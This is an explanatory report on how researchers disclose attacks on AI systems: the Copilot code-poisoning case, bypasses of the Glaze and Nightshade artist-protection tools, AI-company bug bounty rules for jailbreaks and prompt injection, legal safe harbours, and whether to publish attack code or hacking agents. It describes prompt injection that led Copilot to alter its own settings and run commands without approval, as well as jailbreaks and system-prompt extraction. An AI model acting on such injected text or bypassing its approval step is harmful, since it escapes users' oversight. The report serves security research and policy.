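Štorek and colleagues' attack on GitHub Copilot used harmless-looking edits to shared code to make the assistant suggest insecure code. This case most resembles an ordinary software vulnerability report, because it involved a named product with numbered versions and a single vendor. The researchers confirmed the attack on versions 1.239 to 1.243 and reported it, and the vendor had addressed it by the time they submitted their paper. Their description of the demonstration doesn't give the date of the report or the fix.

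They also don't explain there what "addressed" means. The vendor might have blocked the example they sent, or changed how Copilot uses code written by other people. The difference matters a good deal to programmers who rely on Copilot. A researcher could find out which by trying variations of the example on a newer version, as Dropbox did with ChatGPT.

No change the vendor made to Copilot could have protected users of competing products. Štorek and colleagues looked at seven major coding assistants, and none let the programmer see, limit or record the code it automatically collected. Nearly all the language models they tested were vulnerable to the same kind of manipulation. The makers of those assistants and models therefore had reason to want a warning too, even though the researchers had demonstrated a complete attack only on Copilot.

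### Glaze, Nightshade and pictures already online

In the most disputed case, the party to warn was a group of computer scientists at the University of Chicago who made Glaze and Nightshade, two tools for artists. Both tools make small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. Glaze is meant to stop an image generator from learning the artist's style, and Nightshade is meant to make a model that trains on the picture learn something false. Nightshade is a form of data poisoning used by people who object to the training, so an AI company could call a method that defeats it a defence, even though the method leaves artists less protected.

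The first published attack on Glaze, called IMPRESS, appeared in late 2023. According to the Glaze team, the researchers who developed it shared their paper and code. In December 2023, Shan, Wu and colleagues replied for the Glaze team in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*. They said their tests with that code had revealed several limitations, including that IMPRESS did little against the work of artists who weren't already famous.

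*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) soon refuted that objection. It tested simpler methods against Glaze and two similar tools, using pictures by five historical and five contemporary artists. People compared imitations made from protected pictures with imitations made from unprotected ones. If the protection had no effect, they would prefer each kind half the time. With the best single method, they preferred the imitations made from protected pictures in more than 40% of comparisons for the typical artist, whichever tool had protected the work. The result was about the same for historical and contemporary artists.

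Hönig and colleagues told the makers of the tools about their results before publishing them in June 2024. The Glaze team confirmed this and thanked them for testing Glaze rigorously and disclosing the results responsibly. Neither statement specifies how much notice the makers received. The Glaze team then released version 2.1, which Hönig and colleagues accept protects against the specific attacks in their paper.

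The Glaze team and Hönig and colleagues each worked for part of the time without the other's code. Glaze's source code was not public, and its makers were unable to share it, so Hönig and colleagues tested the finished program. But the Glaze team gave them the script it had used in its own evaluation. The researchers found that a standard script from another source weakened Glaze's protection considerably, even before they tried to defeat it.

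The Glaze team first tested the attack with its own version, written from the paper. The team reported that the attack clearly weakened the original Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0, but often spoiled the picture, especially faces and textured work. When Hönig and colleagues later shared their code, the Glaze team acknowledged that it produced better images, so the early tests had made the attack look less effective than it was. Sending the code with the first warning might have avoided this, just as giving a software vendor the steps to reproduce a fault helps it assess the problem.

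The two sides also disagree about whether artists should use such a tool. The Glaze team took the paper to mean that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all", and rejected this. It compared Glaze to spam filters and antivirus programs, which are useful even though people keep finding ways round them. It argued that artists are being harmed now, that most understand no protection is permanent, and that they are willing to treat their pictures again when an update comes out.

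Hönig and colleagues do make a claim close to the one the Glaze team rejected. They write that an insecure tool can leave artists worse off than having none, if it leads them to post work they would otherwise have kept offline. They also want artists to rely on other kinds of protection. The amount of harm depends on how many artists post work because of the tool, which neither side measured. The Glaze team is probably right that some protection helps an artist who would have posted the pictures anyway.

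The comparison with antivirus software is weaker, though. An antivirus update protects the same computer that was at risk before. An artist can treat a picture again and replace it on a website, but can't recall the copies that other people or internet archives have saved. Version 2.1 could therefore help with new pictures, but saved copies kept their old protection. Hönig and colleagues see this as a permanent disadvantage, because the artist has to act first and the imitator can wait for a better method.

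Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools, so the researchers used paid online workers as judges. The Glaze team had argued that such workers may not know much about art. Hönig and colleagues answered that customers may not either, and that an imitation good enough for customers can still take work from an artist.

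A year later, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) attacked Nightshade as well in *LightShed*. On the project's website, they report that their method detected Nightshade-treated pictures with 99.98% accuracy and could then remove the protection. By then, the two Chicago tools had been downloaded 8.8 million times. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists needed to know they were still at risk, and that she hoped to work with others on better tools. The team share their code only with researchers who apply for it by email.

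The LightShed team say in a statement in Briefly's *Tech to protect images against AI scrapers can be beaten* that they followed "strict responsible disclosure protocols", but they don't say whom they told or when. Their statement is weaker evidence than the account of the 2024 disclosure, which the Glaze team confirmed.

### Whom did the embargoes help?

An embargo is worthwhile if attackers don't yet know about the weakness, someone can do something about it in the time allowed, and users lose little by waiting. The Copilot case probably came closest to meeting all three conditions, because a single vendor could change the product before most people heard of the attack. The ChatGPT embargo gave OpenAI time to block one kind of prompt, but the first people who seriously tried variations found a way around the block.

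The argument for secrecy seems weaker for Glaze. Hönig and colleagues used ordinary image-processing techniques older than the protection tools, and they suspected that unskilled imitators had been bypassing the protection from the beginning. If so, secrecy kept little from attackers. Meanwhile, artists who trusted the old version kept posting pictures that no update could protect once someone had copied them. An early public warning, even without details of the method, would have let them decide whether to wait before posting more. A short embargo still had some justification, because the Glaze team needed time to produce an update, and a warning before it was ready might have led artists to give up on protection that still deterred some people.

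In the model extraction case, Google and OpenAI both made their changes around the end of the 90 days, which suggests that a publication deadline can prompt companies to act. That would fit Arora and colleagues' finding that disclosure made software vendors patch faster. But Google and OpenAI may have needed that long to change an interface without breaking their customers' programs. OpenAI's quick response to Dropbox shows that it could act well before a deadline when the change was small.

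These cases may also be unusually favourable. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr are both co-authors on four of the papers: the two on commercial language models, the one on datasets and Hönig's. Of the fourteen people who wrote the model extraction paper, nine worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, the two companies that changed their interfaces. A student without such contacts might wait much longer for a reply, or never get one. Researchers whose warnings went unanswered may also be less likely to describe the attempt in a paper, in which case the published record would overstate how often warnings succeed.

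## Which reports do AI companies accept, and what protects the person reporting?

A researcher who doesn't know anyone at an AI company has to rely on the company's published rules for reporting flaws. The largest companies run bug bounties, which generally pay outsiders for finding attacks that expose someone else's data or act in someone else's account. A person who gets a chatbot to give a forbidden answer usually has to report it another way, often without pay.

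### What five companies accept

In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a policy that defines a security vulnerability as a technical flaw that threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. The policy excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for dangers outside that definition, such as text that hijacks another person's AI agent and makes it leak private information. The bounty also excludes ordinary jailbreaks.

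Anthropic limits its main bug bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code, under rules dated May 2026. People who find jailbreaks have had at least four other routes, and a newcomer could easily pick the wrong one. The bounty rules give one email address for reporting jailbreaks, and Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* gives another. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offers a form for jailbreaks that reliably extract dangerous biological information, and a separate programme covers jailbreaks that help with hacking.

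Google launched an AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask people to report worrying model output through the feedback tool inside each product. Prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But Google accepts reports of attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information, and an attacker could use prompt injection to do either. Google therefore seems to judge a report more by the attack's effect than by its technique.

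Microsoft uses a similar test for Copilot, its AI assistant. Microsoft (2023) announced severity classes for AI flaws, including "inference manipulation", which covers attacks that change a model's response to particular requests without changing the model itself. But it doesn't normally pay for a prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone except the attacker. It also tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. That is reasonable in principle, but an outsider may not be able to tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the product Microsoft built on it.

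Meta divides reports about its open-weight Llama models in much the same way. Its documentation directs people to a feedback form for risky output and to the company's bug bounty for security problems.

| Programme and date of terms | Accepts | Excludes or redirects | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty and CVE policy, March and November 2025 | Technical security flaws | Jailbreaks, hallucinations | Up to $100,000 | After a fix or sufficient mitigation, on a coordinated date |
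| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information | Ordinary jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 | Same basic rules as the security bounty |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty, July 2026 | Jailbreaks that defeat a set biology test | Everything else | $50,000; less for partial success | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic bug bounty, May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | $100 for reports that lead to a documented warning | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
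| Google AI programme, October 2025 | Changes to victims' accounts, data leaks, theft of model parameters | Jailbreaks and other content problems | Up to $20,000 | After reasonable notice to Google |
| Microsoft Copilot bounty, rewards from February 2025, exclusions from May 2026 | Security flaws, including inference manipulation | Prompt injection affecting only the attacker | Up to $30,000; up to $5,000 for moderate flaws | Coordinated with Microsoft |

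The highest rewards are mostly for conventional security flaws. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI raised its top security payment from $20,000 to $100,000. The maximum for its Safety Bug Bounty is less than a tenth of that, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn that maximum, a researcher must also recommend clear steps for reducing the problem. This is hard to do for a weakness in a model, because even the developer may not know how to remove it.

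An invitation can matter more to a researcher's earnings than the published maximum reward. By October 2025 Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo that April, where researchers submitted more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000. If the two totals count the same kinds of payment, nearly all the money went to people Google had invited.

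### Most vendors have less to offer

These five companies have more detailed rules than most. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Vendors generally accepted reports about data access, authorisation and model extraction, but often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations.

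The survey classed 46 of the vendors as proactive on AI vulnerabilities, because they explained what they would accept, and 103 as restrictive. The other 115 didn't address the subject. This may be the hardest case for researchers, who can't tell whether a vendor would welcome a report about its model, ignore it or treat it as evidence of misuse.

The survey also compared the policies with 1,130 AI incidents and 359 academic papers, and concluded that bounty rules had lagged behind both. It appeared in September 2025, just before Google's dedicated programme and several months before OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. These programmes have narrowed the gap at the largest companies, but they don't help someone who finds a flaw in a small company's chatbot.

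### Why companies handle bypasses separately

When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in 2023, it said model safety problems were not "individual, discrete bugs", TechTarget reported. The later extraction of ChatGPT's training data fits this description, since OpenAI's first filter failed to stop Dropbox's variation of the attack.

Companies also have little reason to pay for every new example of a flaw they already acknowledge, because they might spend a lot of money without learning much. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said in Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) that "all currently deployed models are jailbreakable to some extent".

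It can also be hard to decide whether a wrong answer reveals a flaw. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, point out that everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed message is of little use compared with a report of an easy way to get any message past the filter. For cases in between, someone has to compare the errors with the system's normal performance, and usually only the vendor has the data. Cattell and Ghosh warn that a vendor could reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders can't check.

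OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires an attack that hijacks another person's agent to work at least 50% of the time. Researchers can test this before sending a report, but the threshold could exclude serious attacks, because an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable method. If an attack works 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵ chance, or about 83%, of succeeding at least once.

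Google gives a more practical reason for its separate route. Its engineers need details that the feedback tool collects, such as the model version and the user's context, and the fix may be long-term training of the whole model. The tool seems well suited to reporting a single bad answer, but less so to a researcher who needs to explain to an engineer a method that works on many questions.

In an earlier version of the company's scheme, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* drew a broader distinction between security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix, and abuse risks, which often come with useful features that the company wants to keep. The company therefore tries to limit large-scale misuse without removing the feature. The description of abuse risks fits many dual-use abilities of language models quite well, such as explaining chemistry or finding bugs in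 code.

### When companies do pay for a jailbreak

The test of whether an attack harms another user misses some of the worst possible outcomes. If someone uses a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, the victims may never have used the chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore paid for reports of a narrow class of jailbreaks that might enable very serious harm.

The version of OpenAI's scheme that opened in April 2026 offered $25,000 to the first researcher to find a single prompt that made GPT-5.5 answer all five questions in a biology test, from a new conversation and without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward. Applicants need OpenAI's approval to take part.

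Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000 in a 2024 programme. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a later programme, in which the company offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many topics and could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants tested safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released.

These programmes suggest that a bug bounty can cover safeguard bypasses if the company defines success beforehand and considers the harm serious enough to pay for reports of it. Defining success for every rude, false or mildly improper answer would be much harder and would benefit few people.

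In 2026 Anthropic also proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, and opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for reporting them in its model Claude Fable 5. The draft scale runs from 0 to 4 and adds up scores for how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily they could use it and how easily they could find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0 overall, regardless of the other factors.

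Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would count as serious. The same result today would score 0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

A jailbreak receives the full score for being easy to find if it is public and can receive none if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so publishing it can increase its official severity. This is a fair way to estimate immediate danger, but it also gives the company a formal reason to prefer secrecy.

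### When is a flaw "expected behaviour"?

Johann Rehberger's "Month of AI Bugs" was a series of reports, mostly about AI coding agents. One showed that malicious text could lead GitHub Copilot to change its own settings so that it ran commands without asking permission. Microsoft treated this as a vulnerability, gave it a CVE identifier and released a patch. Another report, published in August 2025, covered Devin. Cognition, the company behind Devin, had acknowledged Rehberger's findings in April, but more than 120 days later he had heard of no fix and published them.

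Anthropic takes a different view of a related risk in its coding agent, Claude Code. Users can turn on a mode that lets the agent edit files in its working folder without asking each time. Other software on the computer may then run some of those files. Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic considers this "the responsibility of the user" who turned the mode on and doesn't count it as a vulnerability.

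These cases differ because Claude Code's users chose to give up the approval step, whereas the attack on Copilot removed it for them. Anthropic's position is still open to question, because someone may agree to automatic edits without realising that an edit can cause another program to run. Whether that person has accepted the risk depends on how clearly Anthropic explains it in the product, which a researcher can investigate even if the finding earns no reward.

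Microsoft faced a similar dispute in January 2026, when the security engineer John Russell publicly objected to its decision to close four reports about Copilot. Some concerned ways to make Copilot reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer gives it. Microsoft replied that the reports fell outside its published criteria, for example because an attack crossed no security boundary or affected only the attacker. This reply is consistent with the company's bounty rules, but it means that a researcher who wants Microsoft to act has to demonstrate harm to somebody else, which may require a more dangerous experiment.

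Companies don't agree on which information needs protection. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts and doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing them. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of a model revealing proprietary information related to its reasoning. A leak can therefore be a reportable flaw at one company and harmless at another.

A company may also refuse to pay for a finding that it accepts as real. Anthropic said in May 2026 that it was working on a general fix for bypasses of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. Microsoft likewise excludes types of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". One broad fix is often better than many small ones, but the finder has to trust that the company already knew about the problem, and customers remain exposed until the fix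 is ready.

A finder who disagrees with a vendor can ask a coordinator to take up the case. The CERT Coordination Center did this for machine learning before chatbots became popular. Cattell and Ghosh describe how the security company Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector. The centre published a vulnerability note, so customers could learn of the flaw from someone other than Cylance or Skylight, but the flaw never received a CVE identifier.

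### What may the finder publish?

OpenAI asks researchers to keep a vulnerability private while it works on a fix. Once it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, it will agree on a publication date with the researcher. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until they have the company's written confirmation.

Unlike Project Zero's 90-day rule, neither policy sets a date after which the researcher may publish anyway, so a company can extend the embargo by not finishing its work. A researcher who publishes regardless might lose the legal protection that Anthropic offers only to people who follow its policy.

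Anthropic also requires disclosures to be "unconditional" and forbids threats to publish irresponsibly, which rules out extortion. The policy doesn't specify whether a polite notice that the researcher plans to publish in 90 days would count as a condition, so a cautious researcher would ask before sending one.

Under its new rules, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws in other organisations' services. In its previous disclosure policy, which it closed in May, it also asked them to send separate reports to every affected AI company (Anthropic, 2026). Dropping that request is a small loss, because attacks on one language model often work on others.

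The non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covered all prompts, model responses, findings and communications. There are good reasons to keep a working method for obtaining biological weapons advice private. But the agreement also covered general findings that might help other developers, and it can keep successful disclosures out of the published papers that auditors count. A researcher who wants to write a paper should agree with the company on what can be published before starting.

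### The legal risk of testing

Someone who tests a commercial AI system may break its terms of service, for example by trying to obtain forbidden output. The company can then suspend their account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies discourage independent safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. A company can easily impose a ban, but it can end a research project and stop the researcher from checking whether a flaw is still there.

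In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes some unauthorised access to computers a crime. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the act for good-faith security research. This change was important for people who test ordinary software, but it applies to federal prosecutors and doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

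The policy also "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Good-faith security research usually means looking for security flaws or vulnerabilities, and a researcher who checks whether a chatbot discriminates against women or gives dangerous medical advice may not be doing that.

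Copyright law creates further uncertainty. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Regulators grant exemptions every three years, and have long granted one for good-faith security research. Researchers asked for another to cover testing AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour, but in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined, on the Copyright Office's advice.

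The Copyright Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption would not solve them. Its decision did not make AI testing illegal. The reasoning fits the complaint about account bans, since a company can suspend a user even if copyright law permits the test. For many researchers, the companies' own promises therefore matter more than an exemption would have.

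### What a safe harbour covers

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called on AI companies to make two promises to good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect them from lawsuits. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or other trusted organisations vouch for them, or by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. Researchers need both, because losing an account can stop their work even if the company has promised not to sue.

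Anthropic currently promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but in the safe harbour section it doesn't promise to keep a researcher's account open. The legal promise covers research on "vulnerabilities", and the same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. The earlier policy was more explicit and excluded "adversarial testing of our models". Someone who studies jailbreaks can't be confident that the promise applies to them, even though Anthropic invites them to report what they find.

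Anthropic also decides by itself whether a researcher acted in good faith. It says it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows its guidelines, which should reassure most people. But *Safe Harbor*, published by HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, advises against letting one side decide. It recommends that the company and the researcher try to agree and, if they can't, look to established standards. That would be fairer in a dispute, because a company embarrassed by a report is poorly placed to judge the researcher's motives.

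HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbour for AI research in January. It covers work that older safe harbours may not, such as probing a model's behaviour or bypassing its safeguards. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and to support them if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. This support matters for research on AI agents, which often connect to other companies' services. OpenAI, for example, requires people who test such connections to obey the other company's terms as well.

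Adoption is voluntary, and companies that take part can display a badge on their HackerOne page. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 rules has blank entries for both the conventional and the AI safe harbour. A researcher would have to rely on Anthropic's own wording, though a blank isn't a refusal. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI responded when CyberScoop asked for comment on the new framework.

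OpenAI also runs a network of outside testers whom it selects and commissions. Members have permission for the work they are given, but OpenAI chooses the projects, and some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Such a network can't replace independent research, because the company is unlikely to commission every test its critics would want to run.

Adopting HackerOne's AI safe harbour doesn't change which findings a bounty covers. A company could promise not to sue someone for bypassing a model's safeguards and still decline to pay for the report or fix the weakness. Researchers should check the bounty's scope and the safe harbour separately before testing.

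## Should attack code be published?

Company policies mostly cover when a researcher may publish an attack, with little guidance on how much of it to publish. A researcher who has warned everyone affected still has to decide whether to put working attack code online, where anyone can copy it and it can't be withdrawn. The decision is easiest when the weakness can be fixed everywhere within weeks, and it is hardest when there is no fix.

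### The parts of an attack

Researchers can release the parts of an attack separately. The finding is that a weakness exists, for example that a chatbot will repeat private text from its training data. The method explains how to exploit the weakness, and working code automates the method. Prompts or data are what an attacker gives the model. Results on named targets show which products failed and how often.

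In attacks on language models, the method can be hard to separate from the code. Someone attacking an image classifier usually needs a program to calculate the changes to the image, but someone bypassing a chatbot's safeguards may only need a sentence to paste. A team that keeps its program private but publishes its best prompts in an appendix may have withheld very little.

Shevlane and Dafoe point out that different parts of published research help different people. Highly skilled attackers gain most from a new insight, because they can write the code themselves. Less skilled attackers gain most from the code, and people who can't afford to train a model gain most from a trained one.

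### Choices short of full release

The simplest option is to delay publication. Nasr's team waited 90 days before publishing their attack on ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI time to work on a filter. A delay like this is useful only if someone can use the time to reduce the harm.

Another option is to publish only part of the work. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair software, including programs with unpatched vulnerabilities that the team had reported privately. The team published anonymised scores and the scripts that turn them into tables, but withheld the programs' names, the exploit instructions, the patches and the agents' logs. The types of weakness in these programs appear only as numbered groups.

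Readers can therefore recompute the tables but can't rerun the experiments or inspect the private tests that Heldt and colleagues designed and used for scoring. The team acknowledges this drawback and invites other researchers to apply for controlled access.

They withheld material because publishing it could be dangerous, and because future models might learn the solutions from training data or look them up, so that the test would measure memory instead of skill. Publication becomes much less dangerous once vendors have fixed the flaws and users have installed the fixes. The risk to the test remains, so a team might have a good scientific reason to keep its tasks private long after the security reason has gone.

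In 2019, a University of Washington team built Grover, a model that generates fake news, so that others could study the threat. The team published the code for building it, but for several months shared the larger trained versions only with researchers who requested them by email. It then released those versions to everyone.

Researchers can also release an attack together with a defence. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" did this by adding fingerprint checks to a download tool. But releasing some defences can help attackers. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced Grover, found that when a detector was used to remove the fake articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A forger with a copy of the detector could do the same.

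### Reasons to release the code

Working code makes an attack easier to check. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), two researchers took nearly a month to become confident in an attack that the company's model had devised against a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. They found it much easier to verify an attack on HAWK, another cryptographic scheme, because they could run it from start to finish. Both attacks used AI against other systems, but working code also makes attacks on AI models easier to check.

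Published attack code also lets defenders test a fix against the real attack, and it saves them the time of rebuilding the attack from a description. The Glaze team couldn't run such a test at first.

These are good reasons to share attack code, but not always to publish it. If one company makes the affected product, researchers can send it the code privately. The argument about time supports public release mainly when the defenders are numerous and unknown, such as the users of a popular open-weight model.

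Supporters of release also argue that secrecy offers little protection. The students who replicated GPT-2 did so partly to show that a malicious person could too. Grover's makers argued that attackers could easily build their own model, and that defenders needed one to study. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, thought such models weren't dangerous and criticised OpenAI for delaying GPT-2. When his own team released one, he accepted that it had dangers but said they were a reason for more openness.

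The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, argues that disclosure helps security more in some cases than others. Software flaws are hard to hide, and programmers who learn of them can improve the code. An army gains little by publishing a map of its minefields, because outsiders can suggest few useful improvements. An attack on a model could resemble either case, depending on whether readers can help repair the weakness.

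### Reasons to hold it back

Releasing code is dangerous mainly because it makes an attack easier for people who couldn't have developed it themselves. Some of them wouldn't have understood the paper, and others wouldn't have spent weeks turning it into a program. These people outnumber the experts, so releasing the code can do harm even if a government could repeat the work without it.

A published attack stays dangerous for longer when nobody can repair the weakness. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a flaw in the master-key systems that many offices and hotels use. Someone with an ordinary key to one door could work out the key that opened all of them. Blaze wrote that the only completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. In his own field, publishing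 a flaw usually leads to a patch.

Published code can also become more dangerous without any change to it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes this problem for agents that use language models to hack other systems. Users can often replace the model and keep the rest of the program. Happe and Cito's own agent, Cochise, became 16 to 25 times as successful with a newer generation of models. An agent released because it was too weak to cause harm could therefore be dangerous a year later, and the researcher who released it would have no way to withdraw it.

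### Who gains more from publication?

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest weighing these arguments by asking whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. They consider only security, so a paper that helps attackers slightly more might still be worth publishing for its scientific value.

The harm from publishing an attack depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it or by learning it from one another. If they would, publication does little extra harm. The harm also depends on whether attackers could use what they read. They have to notice the paper and understand it, and they may still need money, data or equipment that it doesn't provide. Research on defences can help attackers too, since a description of a detector may help people avoid it.

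Publication makes the most difference to people of middling ability, because a complete beginner can't use the paper and a leading expert didn't need it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Easy-to-use code extends it to beginners, and an insight that few scientists could have had extends it to experts.

For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about whether they already have the knowledge and can use it. They add three more:

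- How many more people will work on a solution because of the publication?
- Does an effective solution exist, or is the weakness part of how the system fundamentally works?
- How hard is it to get the solution to everyone who needs it?

Their framework excludes the popular argument that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is sensible for anyone setting a common policy, because if every team published on the grounds that others would, none would hold anything back. The advice is harder to follow for a single team that knows a rival's paper is coming out next week.

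Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and will do so more often than publishing software flaws does.

### Is software a poor model for AI?

They argue that AI misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change than software. A software company can often produce a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and users receive it automatically. Criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, but people will go on recognising colleagues by their voices because it is useful and they have done it all their lives.

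This is persuasive for the cases they had in mind, but nearly all of those involve people using AI to deceive or harm others. An attack on a machine learning system exploits a weakness in the product, which the vendor may be able to address. Štorek and colleagues' report on Copilot, for example, led to a change, much as a software vulnerability report would. So the conclusion about AI research in general doesn't automatically apply to offensive machine learning research, although the individual questions do.

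Their description of software also looks optimistic. Earlier research on Python packages found that many patches arrive long after a flaw becomes public. Heldt and colleagues provide some evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same information. They gave three AI systems the same crash reports for 209 publicly known software flaws. One system successfully attacked 201 of the flaws and repaired 178, and another attacked 167 and repaired 120. The third repaired slightly more than it attacked, but that difference could have been due to chance.

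In a separate experiment, an AI defender changed the code, and an AI attacker that could read the changes then tried again. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds. This figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary patches fail, because the attacker also won if the defender's patch broke the program, and the rounds were not independent. An experienced maintainer might also have written better patches than the AI defender did.

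In 92 of 524 periods after a defender had blocked the original attack, at least one other tested attack still worked. Repairs were unfinished in some of those periods, but a software patch can still resemble OpenAI's filter for ChatGPT, which stopped one prompt but not the next. Software and AI may differ less in this respect than Shevlane and Dafoe suggest.

Defenders with good tools can repair software quickly. Mozilla identified 423 security fixes for its Firefox browser in April 2026, when it was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Those fixes were for flaws in ordinary code, though, not weaknesses in a model.

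AI has also made withholding code less effective. Happe and colleagues describe how people without training can now ask a language model to write exploits for them. In 2020 a team could publish its method, keep its program private and expect to exclude most unskilled attackers. Now some of those attackers could have a model write the program from the paper. To exclude them, researchers may also have to withhold part of the method, which makes the paper less useful to everyone else.

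### One hosted service, or every copy

Shevlane and Dafoe's questions have different answers for an attack on one company's hosted service than for an attack that works on every copy of an open-weight model.

| Question | One hosted service | Every open-weight copy |
|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it themselves? | They can only send queries, and the company may notice | They can study the model privately for as long as they like |
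| Who could use a warning? | Mainly one company | The developer and an unknown number of users |
| Is there a repair? | Often a filter or a limit on queries, and later perhaps retraining | A better next version, or protections around each copy |
| How does it reach people? | One change covers every customer | Each user has to act, and attackers can keep the old copy |
| What does the code do afterwards? | It helps outsiders test the repair | It keeps working on old copies |

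When an attack targets a hosted service, it makes sense to release the code after a short delay. The company can change the product for everyone, and outsiders can then use the code to check whether the change works. If the company has blocked only one example without fixing the underlying weakness, the researchers have a better case for keeping the most effective prompts private a little longer.

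Delaying the release of attack code achieves less when the model is open-weight, because the developer can't repair the copies in use. But attackers who have the parameters are also more likely to find the weakness on their own, so publishing the code may help them less. Whether to publish then depends largely on who is running the model.

A business that uses an open-weight model to read its email wants protection from prompt injection. It can limit what the model is allowed to do, and could use published attack code to test those limits. If an attack instead removes the model's refusals, the person running that copy of the model is the attacker and has no reason to install a defence. Published code could still help developers design the next model, but they may not need a polished tool that anyone can use.

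### Agents that hack

Happe and colleagues argue that hacking agents differ from older security tools because nobody can fully predict what an agent will do, how much damage it could cause, or who will be able to use it. Older tools were usually limited in at least one of these respects. Metasploit, for example, made exploits available to many more people, but it contained a fixed set of them and the user chose the target.

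They consider it "practically infeasible" to warn vendors before releasing such an agent, because it isn't built to exploit a particular flaw. This is true of the vendors whose software the agent might attack. But if the agent works best with a hosted model, its authors can warn the company that runs the model, as a few in Happe and Cito's audit did, so that the company can watch for similar use or change its safeguards.

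They think any vulnerability an agent finds should be reported privately as usual, as if a person had found it. They also want researchers to focus explicitly on defence and restrict access to the parts that carry out attacks. Researchers who release an agent should log its actions, name the exact models they tested, and publish a review of what the program refuses to do and how someone might modify it. Testing the agent with at least two models would help show how much of its ability comes from the program and how much from the model.

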